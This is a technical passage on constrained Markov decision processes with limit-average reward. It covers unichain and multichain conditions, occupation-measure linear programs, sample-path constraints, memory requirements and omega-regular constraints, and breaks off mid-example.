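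The linear program is therefore equivalent to the constrained problem, and every feasible problem has an optimal stationary policy. If a controller solved the problem again from a later state with the same thresholds, the linear program would be the same, so the controller would have no reason to change its policy. With discounted reward, it could have a reason to change.

Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, extend the result to countably many states, where the long-run share of time spent in each state may no longer determine the average cost. For example, if a process moves from state n to state n + 1 at every step and incurs a cost of 1 each time, its average cost is 1, but its long-run share of time in each state is zero. Altman and Shwartz prove that, when every stationary policy has a single recurrent class, stationary policies can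 match the long-run shares of any policy for which these shares add up to one.

### The 10% cap in the two-state example

In the running example, the task is again to maximise the share of steps with ★ while keeping it at or below 10%. The balance equation for the ★ state s₁ is x(s₁) = x(s₀,a), and the frequencies satisfy x(s₀,a) + x(s₀,b) + x(s₁) = 1. The optimum reaches the 10% cap, so x(s₁) = x(s₀,a) = 0.1 and x(s₀,b) = 0.8. The policy therefore takes a in s₀ with probability q = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9.

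For general q > 0, the process spends an average of 1/q steps in s₀, including the step on which it takes a, and then one step in s₁. One step in every 1/q + 1 is a ★, so the frequency is q/(1 + q). This frequency is the same if the process starts in s₁, whereas in the discounted version with γ = 0.9, starting there used up the whole cap immediately.

The optimal policy randomises in one state, and there is one constraint. Ross's *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proves the general bound for unichain MDPs, that with K constraints some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most K states. The counting argument from the discounted case still works because one balance equation is redundant and the equation for the total replaces it. For countable state spaces, *Asymptotic properties of constrained Markov decision processes*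 (1993) obtains a bound of K + 1 randomisations by approximating them with finite ones. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) generalises Ross's result to countably many states under very weak conditions.

A controller with memory can also avoid randomisation. For a single constraint, Ross shows that a round-robin policy, which alternates between actions in a fixed pattern, is optimal. In the example, the controller can take b on eight visits to s₀ and a on the ninth. Each cycle then has nine steps in s₀ and one in s₁, so one step in ten is a ★. Ross conjectures that a steering policy, which chooses actions based on the whole past but needs very little storage, is also optimal. In the example, such a policy might take a whenever fewer than 10% of the steps so far have been ★.

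These policies work because limit-average reward depends only on how often the controller takes each action in each state in the long run. Altman and Shwartz look at the conditional frequency of an action, the fraction of visits to a state on which the controller takes it. If these fractions converge along each run, their limits determine the long-run averages. Any rule that takes action a on one ninth of its visits to s₀ in the long run therefore reaches the optimum, even if it behaves differently for the first million steps. Altman and Shwartz point out that this helps a controller that has to estimate unknown probabilities as it runs.

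### Expected and sample-path constraints

Under the policy with q = 1/9, the long-run frequency of ★ is 10% on average over runs and also, with probability one, on an individual run. The gaps between successive ★s are independent and average ten steps, so the law of large numbers applies to each run. As Altman and Shwartz recall, the long-run frequency also equals its average with probability one under any other stationary policy with a single recurrent class. This holds only in the limit, however. After 1,000 steps, the share of ★ has a standard deviation of about 0.85 percentage points, and roughly half of the runs are above the cap.

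A mixture that follows "always a" in 20% of runs and "always b" in the rest also has an expected ★ frequency of 10%, since "always a" has a frequency of 1/2, "always b" has a frequency of 0, and 0.2 · 1/2 = 10%. The mixture satisfies the constraint on the expected frequency and is optimal under it. But each run has a frequency of either 1/2, which is five times the limit, or 0, so a user who sees only one run might not be satisfied.

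A sample-path constraint excludes such mixtures by requiring the long-run average to meet the threshold with probability one. It is the strictest form of satisfaction semantics. *Markov Decision Processes with sample path constraints* (1989) finds that it is equivalent to the usual constraint on the expectation for some classes of MDPs, but that for many others both the feasible and the optimal policies differ.

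In a unichain MDP, requiring the thresholds to hold on almost every run, rather than only in expectation, can rule out some policies, such as the mixture, but it does not lower the best achievable value. By Fatou's lemma, a policy that meets the thresholds on almost every run also meets them in expectation, so it cannot do better than the optimum of the linear program. The stationary policy read off from the program attains this optimum and meets the thresholds on almost every run. A designer can therefore get the stronger guarantee without losing value by using this stationary policy rather than a mixture with the same expected reward.

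This matters for methods that alternate between improving a policy and adjusting multipliers. Randomly picking one of the policies such a method has visited and following it for the whole run is enough for an expected constraint, but may violate the sample-path version. A simple fix in a unichain MDP is to average the occupation measures of these policies and derive a stationary policy from the average. For the mixture above, the average is the solution with x(s₀,b) = 0.8, and the resulting policy has q = 1/9.

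For multichain MDPs, expected and sample-path constraints differ more sharply. *Markov Decision Processes with sample path constraints* reports that under an expected constraint, even nearly optimal stationary policies do not exist in general. Under a sample-path constraint, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* shows that if some policy meets the constraint, then for every ε > 0 there is a stationary policy within ε of the optimum.

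### What happens as γ approaches 1

If the discount factor is close to 1, one would expect the discounted solution to be close to the limit-average one. In the example it is. With a cap of 10%, solving the flow equations for each start state gives these optimal probabilities of taking a in s₀:

| γ | Start in s₀ | Start in s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1235 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.1122 | 0.1010 |
| 0.999 | 0.1112 | 0.1101 |
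| limit-average | 0.1111 | 0.1111 |

As γ approaches 1, the start state matters less and both columns tend to 1/9. The policies for s₀ approach it from above, so each slightly violates the long-run cap. The long-run frequency of ★ is 11.0% at γ = 0.9 and 10.1% at γ = 0.99. The discounted problem allows more ★s later because the run starts with a step that has none. Tightening the threshold a little would compensate for this when discounting is used to approximate a long-run cap.

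In the example, the optimal stationary policy changes with every γ, whereas in the unconstrained case a single deterministic policy is optimal for all γ sufficiently close to 1.

Convergence is not automatic, because the flow equations are linearly independent for γ < 1, but one of the balance equations that replace them at γ = 1 is always redundant. A linear program whose equations lose independence when a small parameter, here 1 − γ, reaches zero is called singularly perturbed, and its solutions can change discontinuously at that point. Altman conjectured in 2006 that the relation between the discounted and the limit-average programs is an example of this, and Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues proved it in *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (2016).

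A jump occurs in the example if the process starts in s₁ and the cap is zero. For every γ < 1 the problem is then infeasible, because the first step is a ★ with weight 1 − γ. With limit-average reward a single ★ has no weight, so the problem is feasible, and taking b forever solves it.

This cannot happen in a unichain MDP if some policy exceeds every threshold. To see this, let V be the optimal limit-average value.

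- As γ approaches 1, the optimal discounted occupation measures can only accumulate at solutions of the limit-average program. The discounted optimum therefore cannot stay above V.
- Take an optimal solution of the limit-average program and move it slightly towards the occupation measure of a stationary policy that exceeds every threshold. The new solution also exceeds every threshold, and by the unichain assumption it belongs to a stationary policy. The discounted rewards of this policy converge to its limit averages, so it is feasible in the discounted problem once γ is close enough to 1, with an objective close to V. The discounted optimum therefore cannot stay below V either.

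Altman and Shwartz established conditions of this kind in a second 1991 paper, *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, which obtains the optimal value and policy for average cost as limits of the discounted ones. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, also treat changes in the costs and transition probabilities, and study singular problems in which the value and the controls jump. For average cost, they assume a single recurrent class. *Continuity of optimal values and solutions for control of Markov chains* (2000) later proved convergence results for general multichain MDPs, so the unichain assumption is convenient for this limit but not necessary.

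### Versions of the assumption

Authors use "unichain" for several conditions. Altman's version, in his 1991 paper with Shwartz, requires that every stationary policy have a single positive recurrent class and that the process reach it in finite expected time. A class is positive recurrent if the expected time to return to each of its states is finite. In a finite MDP, both finiteness requirements always hold, so the condition is that every stationary policy has one recurrent class. Ross requires this only of deterministic policies, which is equivalent for finite MDPs.

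Other versions of the unichain assumption are stronger. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach*, list two from recent work on learning: one requires some state to be recurrent under every policy, and the other rules out periodic chains. Singh and colleagues define unichain in the classical way but also state that the state distribution converges at a geometric rate under every stationary policy. This requires the chain to be aperiodic, but in the running example the chain is periodic under "always a". Periodicity does not affect the linear program, which depends only on averages over time. Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that these averages converge to the stationary distribution with an error of order 1/t after t steps, even for periodic chains.

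*Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and Yang, 2008) gives an example of an MDP that satisfies the classical unichain condition but has no state that is recurrent under every policy. It has four states. In each state, the controller chooses two of the other three, and the process moves to each of those two with probability 1/2. Every recurrent class therefore contains at least three states, and two such classes would not fit into four states, so the MDP is unichain. But the controller can make any given state transient by always choosing actions that avoid it.

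All these versions are qualitative, which is probably their main weakness in practice. The earlier two-state MDP with actions "stay" and "switch" becomes unichain if "stay" moves the process to the other state with probability one in a million. If the controller always chooses "stay", each state then has a long-run share of 1/2 from either start, but about 90% of runs spend their first 100,000 steps entirely in the start state. Ganesh and Aggarwal measure such delays with two constants. The first is the longest expected time to enter the recurrent class. The second is the expected time to get from a state in that class to a state drawn from the stationary distribution, which is 500,000 steps here. Both are finite under the unichain assumption, but they can be very large.

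### Checking the condition

Tsitsiklis's hardness result settled a question that Kallenberg had raised in 2002. Deciding whether the unichain condition fails is in NP, because a graph search can quickly confirm that a given policy has two recurrent classes. The harder part of the proof is a reduction from 3SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for variables so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause has three literals, such as "x₂ is true" or "x₅ is false", and holds if at least one of them does.

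Tsitsiklis builds an MDP with two hub states, H and H′. Every variable has a True state and a False state, and from each of these the controller can go to either hub. From H, the process moves at random to a state for one of the variables or one of the clauses. At a variable's state, the controller picks True or False. At a clause's state, the controller picks one of the clause's three literals and goes to the matching True or False state. From H′, the process moves at random to one of a second set of states, which has one state for each variable and none for clauses, and the controller again picks True or False.

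A policy has two recurrent classes exactly when the process can never get from one hub to the other. To keep the hubs separate, the controller must pick opposite values for each variable after H and after H′, because picking the same value would lead to a shared state that connects them. The values picked after H form a truth assignment. Each clause state also follows H, so the controller must pick a literal there that leads back to H, and that literal is true under the assignment. So a policy with two recurrent classes exists exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

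The difficulty is that choices in different states interact, so knowing which states can follow which is not enough to tell whether an MDP is unichain. Feinberg and Yang show this with a second four-state MDP, in which the controller can move to any other state with certainty. It allows the same transitions as their unichain example, but the controller can cycle between states 1 and 2 or between states 3 and 4, so the MDP is multichain.

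However, the unichain condition is easy to check in several common cases. For example, if all transitions are deterministic, the MDP is multichain exactly if its graph has two cycles with no state in common, and a polynomial-time algorithm can test for that. In the running example, the loop at s₀ and the cycle through s₀ and s₁ share s₀, so the MDP is unichain.

Feinberg and Yang give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether an MDP is unichain if it has a state that is recurrent under every deterministic policy, or a state where some action keeps the process forever. The algorithm finds all the states from which the controller can avoid a given state i forever. It deletes every action that might lead to i, then every state with no actions left, then every action that might lead to a deleted state, and so on. If no states remain, every recurrent class contains i and the MDP is unichain.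 If some remain, some policy has a recurrent class without i. The MDP is then multichain if i is one of the two kinds of state above, but the test is inconclusive if it is not.

Such states are common in applications. Feinberg and Yang mention queues and inventories, where the state with an empty or full buffer is typically recurrent under every policy. The hardness result therefore matters most for large models without such a state.

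### Weaker conditions

An MDP is communicating if the controller can get from any state to any other under some policy. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) equivalently defines it as an MDP in which every stationary policy that gives positive probability to all actions visits every state again and again. A weakly communicating MDP may also have states that are transient under every policy. Tsitsiklis calls this condition weak accessibility and notes that standard graph algorithms can check it in polynomial time.

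For unconstrained problems, weak accessibility is arguably a better assumption than unichain. It guarantees that the optimal limit-average reward is the same from every start state, which is the main reason for assuming unichain there. Tsitsiklis also proves a converse. If weak accessibility fails, there are two states i and j such that the controller can make each one recurrent but cannot reach j from i. Costs that are negative in j and zero or slightly positive elsewhere then make the optimal average cost negative from j but not from i. Small changes to these costs do not remove the difference, so a constant optimum could only be a numerical coincidence. Recent work on learning often starts from weak accessibility, including *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* (Lee, Bravo and Cominetti, 2025) and *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

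With constraints, the optimal policy should also be stationary, so a constant optimal value is not enough. Tsitsiklis therefore calls unichain the natural condition for constrained problems, adding that when it fails, some choice of costs and constraints makes every optimal policy non-stationary. The second claim is too strong for multichain MDPs in general. The robot in front of two one-way doors makes only one choice, and if the rooms offer no further choices, a stationary policy can give the two rooms any probabilities. The claim holds for some very simple MDPs, including the one with "stay" and "switch".

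Yu and colleagues work out how much survives when an MDP with one constraint is only weakly communicating. Under the unichain assumption, the long-run shares that stationary policies can achieve fill the whole polytope defined by the balance equations. In a weakly communicating MDP, some points on its boundary may be missing, but two kinds of points are always achievable:

- Points in the relative interior, where every action that can have a positive share has one. The policy read off from such a point uses all actions, so it has a single recurrent class and the earlier proof applies.
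- The vertices. A vertex describes a deterministic policy on one recurrent class and gives zero mass to all other states. In those states the controller can no longer act arbitrarily, as it could in a unichain MDP, but it can choose actions that lead to the class.

Yu and colleagues deduce that, if some stationary policy is feasible, stationary policies can get arbitrarily close to the value of the linear program, and that the dual problem has the same value. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies*, show that policies with memory can achieve every point of the polytope, including its boundary.

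A weakly communicating MDP may have no stationary policy that attains the optimum. For example, in an MDP with two states and the actions "stay" and "switch", the linear program allows a controller to spend half its time staying in each state. A stationary policy can get arbitrarily close to this by switching very rarely, but it can't match it exactly, because it would have to keep switching forever while the fraction of time it spends switching is zero.

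## What changes when the process is not unichain?

In a multichain MDP, an optimal policy may need memory. The linear program also needs a second set of variables to track how runs get from the start state to the recurrent class where they end up. The program still takes only polynomial time to solve. Multichain MDPs also arise in ω-regular problems, because the product of a unichain MDP and an automaton is often multichain.

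### An optimum that stationary policies approach but never reach

The earlier MDP with the actions "stay" and "switch" has two states, which we call *left* and *right*. Staying in *left* earns 1 on the main reward, staying in *right* earns 1 on the constrained reward, and switching earns nothing. The process starts in *left*. The task is to maximise the main average while keeping the constrained average at least 1/2. Each step earns at most 1 in total, so the two averages add up to at most 1, and no feasible policy has a main average above 1/2.

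A mixture reaches this bound. The controller tosses a fair coin before the first step. If it lands heads, the controller stays in *left* forever. If it lands tails, the controller switches to *right* and stays there. Both expected averages are 1/2.

Now consider a stationary policy that leaves *left* with probability p and *right* with probability q, both positive. It spends a share q/(p + q) of its time in *left* and p/(p + q) in *right*, so the main average is q(1 − p)/(p + q) and the constrained one is p(1 − q)/(p + q). For a given p, raising q increases the main average and lowers the constrained one, so the best q meets the constraint exactly. That gives q = p/(1 + 2p) and a main average of

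(1 − p)/(2 + 2p)

This value is 0.409 at p = 0.1 and 0.490 at p = 0.01, where the controller still spends about one step in a hundred switching. It approaches 1/2 as p approaches 0, but at p = 0 the process never leaves *left* and the constrained average falls to 0. There is therefore no best stationary policy, since lowering a positive p always raises the value.

The gap can be much larger when there is no way back from *right* to *left*, as in a version used by Brázdil and colleagues. If a stationary policy switches with any positive probability, every run ends up in *right* and the main average is 0. If it never switches, the constrained average is 0. The best feasible stationary policy therefore has value 0, while the coin toss still achieves 1/2. This refutes an earlier paper's claim that stationary policies can always come arbitrarily close to the optimum in problems like this.

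With discounted reward, the no-return version does have an optimal stationary policy, which leaves *left* with probability (1 − γ)/γ at each step. At γ = 0.99, this probability is about 0.01 and the value is 0.495. As γ approaches 1, the value approaches the limit-average optimum of 1/2, but the policy approaches "always stay", which violates the constraint. Discounting gives a stationary policy a time scale on which to leave, which limit-average reward does not provide.

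### The second set of variables

The unichain program fails here partly because its balance equations do not depend on the start state. If the no-return process starts in *right*, the program still allows a solution in which the controller spends all its time in *left*, even though no run from *right* can reach *left*.

In *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, Derman and Veinott dropped the assumption of a single recurrent class by using Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition. This method solves a large linear program by working with a few vertices of its feasible set at a time and using multipliers on the constraints to find the next useful vertex. Here, finding that vertex means solving an unconstrained MDP.

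Hordijk and Kallenberg then put the whole problem into one linear program, in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*. It keeps the objective, the thresholds and the balance equations of the unichain program. In place of the single equation that makes the shares sum to one, it has an equation for every state j, with a second set of variables y(s,a) ≥ 0:

Σ_a x(j,a) + Σ_a y(j,a) = α(j) + Σ_{i,a} P(j|i,a)·y(i,a)

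Kallenberg traces the y variables to a program that Denardo and Fox proposed in 1968 for unconstrained multichain problems.

They can be read as describing a controller that first travels towards the part of the MDP where it will remain, then settles and follows the stationary policy read off from x forever. Then y(s,a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s while travelling, and x(j) = Σ_a x(j,a) is the probability that it settles in state j. The new equation for j counts visits to j during the journey. The right-hand side counts them by how the controller got to j, either by starting there or by moving there, and the left-hand side counts them by whether it then settles or takes another travelling step. Adding these equations over all states shows that the x(s,a) sum to one.

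Any feasible solution gives such a controller. Let y(s) = Σ_a y(s,a). On each visit to s while travelling, the controller settles with probability x(s)/(x(s) + y(s)), and otherwise takes action a with probability proportional to y(s,a). When it settles, its state has distribution x. By the balance equations, x is a stationary distribution of the policy it now follows, so at every later step it is in state s and takes action a with probability x(s,a). The long-run shares therefore match the solution.

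In the no-return example, the optimal solution has x = 1/2 for staying in each state and y = 1/2 for switching out of *left*. As in the earlier coin toss, the controller chooses at the first step, with equal probability, whether to stay in *left* forever or switch to *right* and stay there forever.

Hordijk and Kallenberg also prove the converse, that the long-run shares of every policy satisfy these equations for some y. The program's optimum is therefore the optimum over all policies. They also show that the achievable shares are exactly the weighted averages of the shares of deterministic stationary policies, so, as with discounted reward, some mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic stationary policies is optimal. But stationary policies no longer achieve all these averages. In the no-return example they achieve only the two endpoints, all *left* or all *right*.

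Hordijk and Kallenberg conclude that an optimal policy is in general randomised and nonstationary. To find one, they write x as a mixture of deterministic stationary policies, then build a policy that depends on the current state and the step number and has the same probabilities as the mixture at every step. Kallenberg calls this method unattractive in practice because it goes through all deterministic policies and the number of calculations is prohibitive.

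*Achieving target state-action frequencies in multichain average-reward Markov decision processes* (Krass and Vrieze, 2002) gives a much simpler construction. For any achievable long-run shares, it constructs a policy that follows one stationary policy until a random time and another from then on, as the travelling controller does. The paper also shows that a stationary policy is always enough if certain states and actions are added to the MDP. In the no-return example, we could add a copy of *left* that the process can never leave, and an action that leads to it. A stationary policy can then choose between the copy and *right* with probability 1/2 each, because the new state records the decision to stay.

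### When a stationary policy is enough

Not every multichain problem needs memory. One can try to read a stationary policy off a solution (x, y) by using the proportions of x in states where x is positive, and the proportions of y in the other states that the process visits. If the solution is optimal, Kallenberg gives three conditions, each of which guarantees that this policy is optimal too:

- The policy has only one recurrent class.
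- The long-run shares that the policy produces from the given start distribution are equal to x.
- In every state where x and y are both positive, they give the same action probabilities.

If the last condition holds, the controller acts the same way in a state whether it is travelling or has settled, so it does not need to remember which. The no-return example violates this condition because, in *left*, the x variables correspond to staying and the y variables to switching.

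An example from Kallenberg shows how sensitive the answer can be. The controller can move from state 1 to state 2 or state 3. State 2 earns 1 per step and has no exit. The controller can stay in state 3 for no reward or move to state 2. A run starts in state 1 with probability 1/4, state 2 with probability 3/16 and state 3 with probability 9/16. The aim is to maximise the share of time in state 2, subject to a cap.

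Suppose the cap is 1/2. If a stationary policy ever moves from state 3 to state 2, all runs end up in state 2 and exceed the cap. If it never does, at most 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16 of the runs reach state 2. The optimal policy moves from state 3 to state 2 with probability 1/9 at the first step and never again. This adds 1/16, for a total of exactly 1/2, but it requires a policy that depends on the time step.

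With a cap of 1/4, a stationary policy is optimal. It goes from state 1 to state 2 with probability 1/4 and never leaves state 3, which gives a value of 3/16 + 1/16 = 1/4. The linear program has the same optimal value, but in one of its optimal solutions y, every run goes from state 1 to state 3, and some then move on to state 2. The stationary policy read off from this y stays in state 3 and achieves only 3/16.

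To look for an optimal stationary policy, Kallenberg keeps the optimal x fixed and solves a further linear system for a y that agrees with it. If the optimal x is unique and the system has no solution, no stationary policy is optimal. If several x are optimal, one may have to repeat the test for every optimal vertex. Atia and colleagues also seek stationary policies for multichain MDPs, with bounds on the share of time spent in given states. They develop linear programs whose solutions yield such policies.

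### Haviv's example

Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* gives a multichain example with limit-average reward in which the only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle of optimality. Chong, Miller and Adaska work through the example's calculations in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). Such violations do not occur in unichain problems with limit-average reward, though they can occur in constrained discounted problems.

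The process has a probability of 1/2 of entering chain 1, a recurrent class that pays nothing. Otherwise it reaches a fork, where the controller makes its only choice:

| Where the process goes | Reward per step | Share of steps in bad states |
|---|---|---|
| Chain 1, by chance | $0 | 20% |
| Chain 2, by action a at the fork | $10 | 5% |
| Chain 3, by action b at the fork | $20 | 10% |

The expected share of bad steps must not exceed 12.5%. Runs that never reach the fork have probability 0.5 and 20% bad steps. Action a at the fork gives an expected share of 0.5 · 20% + 0.5 · 5% = 12.5%, and action b gives 0.5 · 20% + 0.5 · 10% = 15%. Since a already reaches the cap, choosing b with any positive probability would push the share over it, so "always a" is the only feasible policy. A controller that started at the fork would choose b, which earns twice as much and, with 10% bad steps, stays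 under the cap. The optimal policy must choose a there because the runs that miss the fork have so many bad steps.

Chong and colleagues recover a form of Bellman's principle by adjusting the cap as the process runs. Chain 1 uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points, leaving 2.5 for the runs that reach the fork. Those are half of all runs, so up to 5% of their steps can be bad, and under a 5% cap action a is the right choice. Chong and colleagues prove that this kind of adjustment works more generally, given a policy and multipliers that satisfy their optimality conditions.

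The adjusted cap can also become odd. In another of their examples, a person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30% and has a small chance of winning the lottery. Without a win, living modestly keeps the share at 20%. The unused 10 percentage points raise the cap for the few runs with a win. If the chance of winning is 1%, the cap after a win is 30% + 10% · 99 = 1,020%, which imposes no limit. The optimal policy squanders the prize whenever the chance of winning is below 1 in 11.

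Haviv proposed using sample-path constraints. A policy satisfies such a constraint from the start state if and only if it satisfies it from every state it can reach. The cap is therefore the same in all of those states, and what happens on other runs neither tightens nor loosens it. In the lottery example, a policy that squanders the prize is no longer feasible.

As Haviv acknowledges, however, no policy in this example meets the sample-path constraint, because half of the runs enter chain 1 and have 20% bad steps whatever the controller does. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what the controller can affect, which here means chains 2 and 3. Action b is then optimal both from the start and at the fork, but the expected share of bad steps rises to 15%. That is acceptable if the cap is meant to protect the user of each individual system. If the cap limits the total emissions of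 a large fleet, for example, the emissions in chain 1 count and action a is the right choice.

### Constraints on every run

A sample-path constraint also restores near-optimal stationary policies. Ross and Varadarajan proved this for communicating MDPs in *Markov Decision Processes with sample path constraints* by constructing such policies with a parametric linear program. Their later paper, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, covers the general case with one constraint by splitting the state space into maximal recurrent classes and a set of transient states. These classes are the state sets of the maximal end components.

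The split helps because almost every run eventually stays in one of these classes, and its long-run average depends only on what happens there. One can therefore solve a constrained problem within each class separately. If no policy meets the constraint in a class, the controller must ensure that the process has probability zero of ending up there. One then assigns each other class the best average reward achievable in it under the constraint. The remaining problem, steering the process towards the classes with the highest values, is unconstrained, and a deterministic stationary policy can solve it.

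With an expected constraint, the classes cannot be treated separately, because a good average in one can make up for a bad average in another. The controller may then have to send fixed fractions of the runs to different classes, and stationary policies can fail badly in such cases.

For *left* and *right*, with a threshold of 1/2 on the constrained average, the two types of constraint compare as follows:

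| Constraint | Switching back is possible | No way back |
|---|---|---|
| On the expected average | Optimum 1/2; stationary policies only approach it | Optimum 1/2; the best stationary policy gets 0 |
| On almost every run | Optimum 1/2; stationary policies only approach it | Optimum 0; a stationary policy reaches it |

In a unichain MDP, imposing the constraint on almost every run does not lower the optimum. In this example, where there is no way back, doing so lowers the optimum from 1/2 to 0 because every run has to end up in *right*. Stationary policies come close to the optimum under a sample-path constraint partly because the constraint rules out the mixtures that they cannot reproduce.

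### How much memory a controller needs

Brázdil and colleagues determine how much memory a policy needs when there are several limit-average rewards. They treat both expectation semantics and satisfaction semantics, where a run succeeds only if its averages reach all the thresholds.

For expectations, two memory states are enough, whatever the size of the MDP and the number of rewards. One state means the controller is still travelling and the other means it has settled, and the controller decides at random when to switch. If the controller can randomise its actions but not its memory updates, finite memory is still enough, but it may need more than two states. The no-return example shows that both memory and randomisation are necessary, even to get within 0.1 of the optimum.

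Their linear program resembles Hordijk and Kallenberg's but has looser requirements on where the controller settles. The probability of settling somewhere in a maximal end component must equal the total share of time that x assigns to it, but the probabilities for individual states need not match. This suffices because the controller can move from any state in the component to any other before it adopts its final policy.

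For satisfaction semantics, a controller may need unlimited memory. Suppose switching back is possible and both averages should be at least 1/2 on the same run. The coin toss fails because each run has one average of 1 and one of 0. The controller can instead stay in *left* for one step and then in *right* for one, then two steps in each, then three, and so on. After n rounds it has taken about n² steps and switched only 2n times, so the fraction of time spent switching tends to zero. The current block also becomes a negligible part of the run, so both averages converge to 1/2.

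No finite-memory controller can do this, even on a small fraction of runs. The MDP and the controller's memory together form a finite Markov chain, and every run ends up in one of its recurrent classes. If the controller ever switches in that class, it switches with a positive long-run frequency, so the two averages add up to less than 1. If it never switches there, one of the averages is 0.

A policy needs unlimited memory only to meet the thresholds exactly. Brázdil and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0, some randomised stationary policy achieves the same probability of success with all thresholds lowered by ε. An exact solution follows a sequence of such policies, each with a smaller ε and for a longer period than the last, as the growing blocks do. Stationary policies are therefore adequate in practice for this kind of satisfaction problem, although they can be far from optimal for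 expectations. They are adequate here because all runs have the same target, so the controller never has to divide them between different outcomes.

As the linear program suggests, checking whether given thresholds are achievable takes polynomial time under either semantics. Each point on the trade-off curve between the rewards has a policy that attains it. Approximating the whole curve takes time exponential in the number of rewards but polynomial in the size of the MDP. Chatterjee and colleagues obtain similar bounds for problems that combine the two semantics.

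## Why can ω-regular constraints defeat every stationary policy?

If a stationary policy has only one recurrent class, almost all of its runs behave alike in the long run, so a specification about long-run behaviour holds in almost all of them or almost none. But an ω-regular constraint can require 90% of runs to behave one way while the objective favours the opposite, and such a policy cannot split its runs 90 to 10.

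In the constrained ω-regular problem that Wagner and colleagues study, with specifications L and L′ and a threshold p, the task is to

maximise Pr(the run satisfies L) subject to Pr(the run satisfies L′) ≥ p.

The controller may use any history-dependent policy or mixture.

### The 0–1 argument

In a unichain MDP, a stationary policy satisfies any prefix-independent specification with probability 0 or 1. To prove this, we fix a state z in the recurrent class. With probability 1, a run visits z infinitely often, and we cut the run at each visit. The policy acts in the same way after every visit to z, so the pieces between visits are independent and have the same distribution. Because the specification is prefix-independent, we can discard everything before the nth visit, for any n, without changing whether the run satisfies the specification. By Kolmogorov's 0–1 law, an event that depends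 on a sequence of independent pieces, but not on any finite number of them, has probability 0 or 1.

The argument fails without the unichain assumption. If a robot picks the left of two one-way doors with probability 0.3, and only the left room has a charger, then "charges infinitely often" has probability 0.3. The argument also fails without prefix-independence. In the two-state example, "★ at the next step" has probability q, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The definition of prefix-independence must also allow replacing a prefix with one of a different length. "★ at infinitely many even-numbered steps" is not prefix-independent in this sense, because deleting the first step swaps even and odd.

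The unichain assumption, which guarantees an optimal stationary policy for limit-average reward, also implies that every stationary policy satisfies a prefix-independent specification with probability either 0 or 1. Which of the two it is depends only on which actions the policy uses, not on how often it uses them. A stationary policy meets a constraint on rewards by adjusting its action probabilities, but this has no effect on the probability of satisfying the specification if the set of actions used stays the same.

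### A cap on runs instead of steps

In the two-state example, let L be □◇★ (★ occurs infinitely often), let L′ be its complement ◇□¬★, and let p = 0.9. Every run satisfies exactly one of the two, so no feasible policy satisfies L with probability above 0.1.

| Policy | Pr(L′) | Pr(L) | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, q = 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Stationary, any q > 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Mixture: 90% "always b", 10% "always a" | 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |

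The only feasible stationary policy scores 0, while the mixture scores 0.1 and is optimal.

Stationary policies do not come close to the optimum here, although in the earlier MDP with "stay" and "switch" they could approach the best limit-average reward by switching very rarely. Lowering q to one in a billion delays the first ★ by about a billion steps, but almost every run still has infinitely many ★s. The share of steps with ★ is q/(1 + q), which falls smoothly to 0 as q does, whereas the probability of □◇★ stays at 1 until q is exactly 0. The policy with q = 1/9, which solves the problem with the 10% cap on steps, therefore violates the 10% cap on runs as badly as "always a" does.

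Loosening the constraint does not help stationary policies either, unless it is dropped entirely. With p = 0.01, the best mixture satisfies L with probability 0.99, but the best feasible stationary policy still satisfies it with probability 0.

A policy that also uses the step number can match the rewards of any other policy, but it still produces infinitely many ★s with probability either 0 or 1. Suppose the controller takes a in s₀ at step t with probability qₜ, and let h(t) be the probability of infinitely many ★s for a run that is in s₀ at step t. By Lévy's 0–1 law, the probability of an event given the first t steps tends to 1 on runs where the event occurs and to 0 on the others. A run with finitely many ★s is in s₀ at every late step, so h(t) must tend to 0. A run with infinitely many ★s keeps returning to s₀, and h(t) must tend to 1 along those visits. But h is the same sequence for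 all runs, so the two kinds of run can't both have positive probability.

Making the policy stationary on the product MDP doesn't help either, at least with the smallest suitable automaton, which records only whether the last label was ★. The policy then takes a in s₀ with one probability just after a ★ and another on all other visits. If the second probability is 0, no run reaches ★, and if it is positive, almost every run contains infinitely many ★s. An automaton with extra states might store the missing information, for instance by recording the first action, but the specification doesn't require it to.

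Memory without randomisation also fails. All transitions in the example are deterministic, so a deterministic policy produces a single run, however much memory it uses, and satisfies L with probability 0 or 1. The controller needs one random choice and one bit of memory. It can take a at the first step with probability 0.1, then repeat its first action on every later visit to s₀.

### Deciding once whether to stay

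Wagner and colleagues illustrate the failure with a multichain MDP. In the start state, action a stays put and action b leaves for good, with equal chances of ending in a target state or a forbidden one. The controller should maximise the probability of reaching the target while avoiding the forbidden state with probability at least 0.9. It does best by leaving in 20% of runs, so that 10% reach the target and 10% the forbidden state. A stationary policy cannot do this because it chooses b with the same probability at every step, so it leaves with probability either 0 or 1. Choosing once at the start between "always a" and "always b", with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, achieves the optimum.

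Leaving is irreversible in that example, as in the earlier limit-average one, where the controller could not return from *right* to *left*. The two-state example shows that the failure does not require irreversible moves, since it is unichain and the controller can always return to s₀.

Stationary policies do suffice when all the specifications are about reaching states that have no exit. This result comes from Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. In their introductory example, the controller makes a single choice among three actions:

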